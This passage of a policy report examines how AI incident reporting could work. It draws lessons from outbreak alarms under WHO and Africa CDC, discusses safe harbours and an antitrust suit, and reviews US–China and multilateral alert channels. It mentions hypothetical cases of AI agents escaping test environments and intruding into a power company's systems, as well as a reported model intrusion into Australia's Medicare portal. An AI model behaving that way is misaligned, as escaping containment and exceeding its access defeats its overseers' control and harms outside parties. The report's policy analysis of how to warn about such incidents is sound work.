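AI developers are mostly in the position of the countries outside the belt, because they can often deny an incident without anyone being able to contradict them. Malani and Laxminarayan list companies that find defects in their own products among the cases their model fits. A developer that reports an incident faces reactions from several directions:

| Who reacts | What the developer may lose | What the law could do about it |
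|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Fines, orders to withdraw a model | Waive or reduce penalties for early reports |
| Injured people | Damages and legal costs | Keep the report itself out of court, though not the facts |
| Customers and investors | Sales, share price | Little, unless the report stays confidential |
| Rivals | Technical secrets, an advantage in marketing | Restrict how recipients use the report |

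A developer that reports an incident usually gets no help in return. In the earlier example, with no help (H = 0) and a 20% chance of discovery, the developer loses 100 by reporting and an average of 24 by staying silent. Fines alone could not easily correct this, because they would have to raise the loss from discovered concealment from 120 to more than 500. Several modest changes together could make reporting the better choice. If legal protection cut the loss from reporting to 60, technical help was worth 20, and better monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 40%, the developer would lose 40 by reporting and an average of 48 by staying silent.

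These numbers are invented, and real companies have other motives. Some employees would resign over a cover-up, and a company that sells itself as trustworthy has more to lose from one. OpenAI eventually told Australia about the Medicare intrusion. But when it told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, it received formal questions. Other developers will have noticed that reporting led to questions, and this problem is hard to solve because the questions were reasonable.

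The model's result about surveillance may matter even more for AI. A developer that expects to be punished for whatever it finds has less reason to search its old records, and outsiders can't tell a clean record from an unchecked one. A reporting law should therefore require developers to search, and should treat faults they find through diligent searching more leniently than faults they miss through neglect.

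### Safe harbours and no-blame reporting

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use an early, candid report to punish the person who made it. No-blame reporting is the wider practice of investigating what went wrong without seeking to punish anyone. American aviation uses both. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and removes names from reports. If the pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the fine or suspension, but the waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

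The most useful part of this arrangement is probably the separation between the body that learns from reports and the body that punishes. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries and found few reporting systems that both promote learning and hold companies to account, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. An AI scheme could likewise have one office that receives candid reports and another that enforces the law with evidence it gathers itself.

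The evidence that such promises produce more reports is at most suggestive. Aviation's voluntary scheme is well used, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But these collisions are rarely anyone's fault, so we can infer little from the figure about whether people report mistakes they would rather hide. Pilots are also individuals who fear losing their licences, whereas a large AI developer has lawyers and may worry more about losing customers than about a fine.

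Voluntary reporting has done worse in health care. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that it missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. The paper recommends mandatory reports for defined incidents, voluntary reports for the rest, and a channel for reports from the public.

Telling people what came of their reports is a cheaper measure that may also help. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a survey of field epidemiologists, 61% said that giving officials this feedback had a high impact on outbreak reporting, while only 45% said so of paying or rewarding them. Learning that a report had led another developer to fix the same fault might similarly encourage an engineer at an AI company.

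Critics object that a safe harbour shields negligence. A developer could skip an inexpensive test, release a dangerous model, report the resulting harm promptly and face no penalty. Other companies would learn that reporting promptly costs less than testing carefully. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is a weakness of any broad promise of protection.

A narrower promise would avoid much of the problem. It could protect a developer from fines only if the developer reported within a few days of the first credible sign, kept its records, answered questions and repaired the fault. It would exclude recklessness, false statements and repeated failures of the same kind. Injured people could still sue, using evidence from other sources. But each exception makes the promise less certain, and a lawyer who isn't sure a client qualifies will advise saying nothing. This uncertainty is a good reason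 to start with a trial, as GovAI recommends. The trial should count the incidents discovered in other ways, since a rise in reports could come entirely from trivial incidents.

Safe harbours are harder to provide across borders. A promise from California would not stop Australia from prosecuting, and Australia is already examining whether OpenAI's model broke its laws. Affected governments would have to make their own promises. They could agree, for instance, to use the contents of a first warning only to protect their systems, but still gather evidence for a prosecution independently. A government that refused would keep all its powers but might hear about fewer incidents.

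### The antitrust suit over slowing AI

Competition law also applies to developers that share warnings with each other. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

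The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

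The suit does not challenge incident reporting. The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together, and accept that each company may slow down by itself, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A court would still have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

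A developer can reduce the legal risk of sharing a warning by reporting only the incident, such as a certain kind of agent leaving its test environment, and letting each rival decide separately whether to pause its own tests. The risk grows if the companies discuss the pause with each other or if the warning mentions release dates or prices. Sending warnings through a common hub would help, because the hub could remove commercial details and keep a record of what it passed on. A legal duty to report to a government would be safer still, since the company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with competitors.

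Even a weak lawsuit can make companies more cautious, though. A company lawyer who has read the complaint may want to approve every message to a rival, which would delay urgent warnings. Written guidance from the competition authorities on what a warning may contain would remove much of that delay, even without a formal exemption.

### When the penalty is deserved

The comparison with outbreaks fails on blame, because an AI incident may result from the reporting company's own choices. Nobody in South Africa caused Omicron by finding it, and the travel bans hurt hotel workers who had no part in the decision to report. But if a developer ignored its testers' warnings, customers who leave and regulators who fine it are responding sensibly, and protecting the company from every such loss would leave its victims worse off. A developer should lose less by reporting a fault than by hiding it, but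 it should still pay for the harm.

Some reactions to AI incidents resemble travel bans. The US ban in June 2026 on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, also shut out people who defended allied countries' networks. Under a rule like Article 43, a government would be expected to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the fault and publish its reasons within two days. Judging by the IHR, perhaps a quarter of governments would ignore the rule in a crisis, but the others would have a standard to follow.

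Protection should also depend on who is reporting. A clinic that finds its dosing software has harmed children may face lawsuits from their families and a drop in patients, even though it did not build the model and could not inspect it. The clinic's position resembles South Africa's much more than the developer's does, so the clinic has a stronger claim to a broad safe harbour.

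## Who may raise the alarm: global, regional and bilateral channels

Many governments closed their borders soon after WHO declared a global emergency over Ebola in 2014. A declaration can hurt the countries that most need help, and a late one can lead to more deaths, so it matters who decides and how. The heads of WHO and Africa CDC can now each declare an international emergency over an outbreak in Africa. Nobody has an equivalent power for AI incidents, although governments have started to set up channels that could carry a warning.

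### How WHO declares a global emergency

WHO's Director-General may declare a public health emergency of international concern if an event meets three conditions. It must be extraordinary, it must put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and it must potentially require a coordinated international response. Many outbreaks could meet these conditions, so the decision depends heavily on judgement. Article 12 of the IHR, in the amended text from the European Commission, sets out the procedure:

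1. The Director-General consults the states where the event is happening.
2. If they agree that it is an emergency, the Director-General asks a committee of outside experts what countries should do about it.
3. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency.
4. The Director-General decides, and issues recommendations that expire after three months unless WHO extends them.

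An affected state can therefore delay a declaration but can't veto it. After a declaration, the 2024 amendments require WHO to work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, treatments and tests.

The committee meets in private, and WHO publishes only part of its reasoning. The Director-General doesn't have to follow its advice but has departed from it only once. Critics suspect that the committee applies the legal test inconsistently, and outsiders have no good way to check.

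The 2014 delay damaged WHO's reputation the most. Its office in Guinea reported Ebola in March, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, more than four months later. By then the virus was spreading widely in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and patients had reached Nigeria and the United States. Many people concluded that WHO had acted only when rich countries felt threatened. More than 11,000 people had died in West Africa by the time the epidemic ended in 2016.

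Since September 2025 there has been a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a global emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
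- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action, involving whole governments and societies.

The references to high risk allow the Director-General to act before hospitals are full. The amended IHR attach mostly the same powers to both levels, so the new one is mainly a stronger signal. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of a global emergency and did not adopt proposals to let WHO declare regional emergencies. WHO therefore still has no formal alarm for an outbreak that is worrying but does not yet qualify as a global emergency.

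### Africa CDC's continental emergency

In 2022, the African Union gave Africa CDC its own power to declare emergencies, after African countries had waited behind richer countries for COVID-19 vaccines. The EU gained a similar power that year. Africa CDC first used its power on 13 August 2024, over mpox, a viral disease then spreading in more than a dozen African countries. WHO declared a global emergency the next day.

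The legal basis for a continental emergency is thin. Africa CDC's statute requires "close consultation with affected member states" but doesn't define such an emergency or give criteria for declaring one. The experts who advised the agency on mpox defined it themselves as a significant event that puts other countries at risk and requires immediate action across the continent. They also drew up criteria in nine areas, including the severity of the disease, the strain on health systems and public fear, though later advisers could write different criteria.

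Africa CDC's statements cite different parts of the statute. *Ebola Response* (2026), issued shortly before the agency's second declaration, refers to Article 12. The declaration relies on Article 3, but the passage it quotes is about responding to emergencies and does not explain how to declare one.

Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* (2026) introduces an essay on this power by Roojin Habibi, the lab's research director for global health law. Habibi considers it a legitimate answer to a global system that has long neglected African lives. It allows African governments to call an outbreak urgent without waiting for WHO, and the mpox declaration may have pushed WHO to act. (A gap of one day proves little, since WHO may have been about to act anyway.)

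Habibi worries that the regional power could reproduce the faults of the global one. Neither organisation has enough money or staff to deliver vaccines, tests and health workers by itself, so two separate alarms could confuse governments and encourage rivalry without bringing any more help. Money that depends on declarations also arrives in a crisis and disappears afterwards, when countries need it to build laboratories and train staff. Habibi wants African governments to negotiate clear legal criteria, and donors to provide steadier funding.

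Nicaise Ndembi and colleagues, who sat on the group that advised Africa CDC on mpox, defend the declaration as a major step towards "regional ownership" of outbreak response. They say their criteria make such decisions transparent and consistent. They are defending their own advice, but later events partly support them. Within weeks the two organisations had a joint plan with one team and one budget, and their work together expanded testing and vaccination.

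WHO ended its mpox emergency in September 2025, but Africa CDC extended its own, according to CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*. Africa CDC's advisers thought the declaration was still needed to preserve political will, raise money and keep countries alert (Africa CDC, 2025). These reasons are understandable, but a health ministry learns less about the current danger from an alarm that stays on partly to attract funding.

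### Two alarms over Ebola in 2026

Africa CDC's second continental emergency was for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. This time WHO acted first, again by one day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 May | Congo and Uganda declare outbreaks; Africa CDC warns of regional spread |
| 16 May | Africa CDC consults more than 130 people from governments, donors and aid agencies |
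| 17 May | WHO declares a global emergency |
| 18 May | Africa CDC declares a continental emergency |
| 19 May | WHO's expert committee meets and agrees with the declaration |
| 22 May | WHO publishes the committee's recommendations |
| 5 June | Africa CDC and WHO launch a joint plan |

WHO (2026) acknowledged that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the committee. Article 12 allowed this because the affected governments had been consulted and did not object. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains how the outbreak met the three conditions. Only ten cases had been confirmed, eight in Congo and two in Uganda. But laboratories had found the virus in eight of the first 13 samples, and people were dying in unexplained clusters across Ituri province, so WHO concluded that the outbreak was probably much larger. There was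 no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus. The virus had already crossed a border, and countries needed to coordinate their response.

The conclusion was correct, as Congo's confirmed cases rose from 51 by 20 May to 515 by 6 June. WHO had treated uncertainty as a reason to act, which would be a useful principle for AI. When a developer discovers that its agents have left a test environment but doesn't yet know what they have reached, that uncertainty is itself a reason to warn others.

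But the quick alarm did not stop the epidemic. The November edition of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in Congo, including 5,678 deaths. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it. WHO calls insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. In October, Africa CDC (2026) called the continent's health ministers to an urgent meeting after cases appeared in Kenya and Nigeria.

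Boum, Dereje and colleagues (2026), in *Ebola disease outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus in Africa*, present the continental declaration as evidence of growing African leadership. All ten of them work for Africa CDC, including its head, and they wrote early in the outbreak. They note that the agency had experts on the ground within 72 hours. But WHO had already raised the alarm, so the declaration added little as a warning. Its value was mostly political, because Africa CDC could bring in presidents and the African Union's leadership, and agree on a joint plan with WHO as a partner.

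Funding remained the weak point, as Habibi had argued. The June edition of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Africa CDC initially found $2 million of its own and WHO released $3.9 million, compared with the $518 million requested in the joint plan.

### When a large member leaves

The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, rejected the 2024 IHR amendments that July and declared the withdrawal complete in January 2026. Because it no longer considers itself bound by the IHR, other countries can't be sure that it would notify WHO of a dangerous outbreak at home or answer a request for verification. American laboratories may still share their findings, but other governments can't rely on that when they prepare for outbreaks.

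The United States loses less, partly because WHO publishes its emergency declarations, which non-members can read. Africa CDC also included the United States among the donors at its 16 May meeting, and US bilateral health agreements provide another source of information. The country still has a direct interest in early warnings, since one of the first people to catch Ebola in the 2026 outbreak was an American working in Congo.

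A small country such as Samoa can't negotiate 36 bilateral agreements or send its own epidemiologists to Ituri. A global warning system is vulnerable because the members best able to replace it have the least reason to stay, and everyone else loses their reports when they leave. An AI warning system would be even more vulnerable, because most of the leading developers are in two countries. If either country stayed out, the other members would miss a large share of the useful reports.

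### Global and voluntary channels for AI

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A UN process would include every government, even the many that have no AI industry. But a year is very short. The 2005 revision of the IHR took about four years from the SARS outbreak to its entry into force, even though it built on an existing treaty and organisation.

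Chatham House reviewed three past crises for lessons about AI and found that emergencies speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. Central banks could respond to the 2008 financial crisis because they already had the powers and the staff. But poorer countries had little influence over the banking rules that followed, even though the crisis hurt them too. Countries without AI developers therefore have good reason to negotiate before a crisis, when the large powers are not yet rushing to write rules.

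Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

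One advantage of the Paris Call over the IHR is that companies signed it themselves, so a developer could warn the other signatories without first persuading its home government to pass on the message. But each signatory could interpret "serious" differently, and nobody is responsible for asking a company why it stayed silent.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two main home states may set up a channel of their own. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

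President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The two accounts agree on the main points, which are a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American one refers to "super intelligence" incidents and the Chinese one to AI incidents. President Trump prefers the first term for AI in general, so the two terms may mean the same thing here, but the difference could cause trouble if officials ever have to decide whether a failure of an ordinary AI system counts.

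*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. On 12 November the governments were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange good practice on testing advanced models, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

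EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly which incidents are reportable, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

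Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and enter the computers of a Chinese power company. If the channel between the two governments has no threshold, officials in Washington may spend days deciding whether to use it. If it has no staff who understand AI, whoever answers in Beijing may not know what to ask. And if the governments haven't agreed on the next step, Chinese officials can't tell whether to expect logs, an apology or no reply. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support alone produces "a channel rather than a process". Both countries also need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

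### A design for the channel, and the unanswered hotlines

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a design for a bilateral channel a few months before the September summit. The channel would be voluntary and carry only factual, technical information about incidents. It would require no enforceable commitments, which should make it easier to agree on. It would cover only dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft of a model by criminals and unintended effects across borders. Disputes over blame, and incidents that one state had plainly caused on purpose, would be handled elsewhere.

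Civilian agencies would run the channel. On the American side, the State Department could lead because it already runs a centre that exchanges nuclear notifications. CAISI could supply the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Officials would use the channel regularly for minor exchanges so that it would work in an emergency.

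Hotlines between China and the United States have failed in several crises. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate defence line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. The defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and a serious AI incident could be over by then. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day.

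All four failures happened when the two governments were in dispute. Moving the channel away from the armed forces and limiting it to shared dangers should help, but only if both sides can recognise a shared danger in time. In the power company example, China would not know at first whether the agents had escaped or somebody had sent them. The sender should therefore use the first message to report what happened and what to check, without waiting for either side to establish the cause.

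Regular use would also reveal practical faults. WHO's drills in the Western Pacific showed that many focal points could not be reached by phone. A monthly test call between Washington and Beijing would take almost no effort, and a missed call would be an early sign of trouble.

A voluntary channel still allows either government to say nothing. Karson and Koh also set a high threshold, covering only discrete events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, nor would psychological harm that builds up slowly among chatbot users. A narrow scope makes sense for a channel between two rivals, but it leaves most AI incidents to other channels.

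### Whether it would warn anyone else

The September statements don't commit either government to pass a warning on. Karson and Koh start with two countries because a small group is easier to coordinate, but they leave room for others to join later. If criminals stole an American model that could attack banks, Washington might tell Beijing within hours while Kenya's central bank heard nothing.

The United States would probably warn its allies, and China would probably warn its own partners. China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026), but it isn't clear that these partnerships cover warnings. Countries would receive the news at different times and in different versions, and those close to neither power might not receive it at all.

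The two governments could fix part of this with one more rule. When an alert concerns a danger to other countries, the sender would prepare a second version containing only the defensive advice, and a common hub would send it to everyone within a day. The technical details and any discussion of blame would stay between the two governments. They might accept this because an infected bank or airline abroad can also disrupt their own banks and airlines.

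The rule would not help when neither power is affected. A fault in an American model that harmed patients only in Kenya and Peru would give the United States no reason to call China. For that kind of incident, the affected states need a channel they can start themselves, such as Singapore's proposed pilot, which would accept reports from AI users.

| Channel | Speed | Trust | Coverage | States without AI developers |
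|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Potentially hours | Low, but only two parties have to cooperate | Two governments that are home to most leading developers | No place |
| Paris Call | No deadline | Fairly high among volunteers | Six countries and ten companies | Included only if they sign |
| Singapore's pilot | Not yet decided | Has to be built | Whoever volunteers | Can report what their users see |
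| UN framework | Slow to negotiate; unknown in use | Low across so many governments | Potentially every country | A seat, but little technical information |
| Regional body | Potentially days | Varies with the region | One region | Could be the majority |

### Whether a regional body could speak for them

A regional body could give these states a stronger voice, as Africa CDC does in health. It could combine reports from several regulators, raise an alarm without asking a larger power for permission, and question a developer on behalf of all its members. It could also ask to receive the defensive version of any US–China alert, since the two powers might find it easier to share this with one body than with dozens of governments.

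An African AI body would know much less than Africa CDC does in an outbreak, because it could not enter a developer's data centre in California the way Africa CDC can send epidemiologists to Ituri. It would have to base its alarms on what people in the region had seen, which would often be enough for a first warning. If regulators in four countries report that the same dosing assistant gives dangerous advice, the body can tell hospitals to stop using it before anyone knows why it failed.

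ASEAN decides by consensus, so a member that feared embarrassment could block an alarm unless governments had delegated the decision beforehand. The African Union has delegated such decisions in health, so Africa CDC could act on Ebola within three days without a vote of all 55 members.

A regional AI body should also avoid the vagueness of Africa CDC's statute. The AI body's founding rules could allow an alarm when the same fault appears in at least two member countries, could cause serious harm and needs action before the developer is likely to explain it. The rules should name the official who decides whether to raise an alarm and require that official to publish the reasons. Each alarm could expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified an extension, to prevent anyone from prolonging it mainly to raise money.
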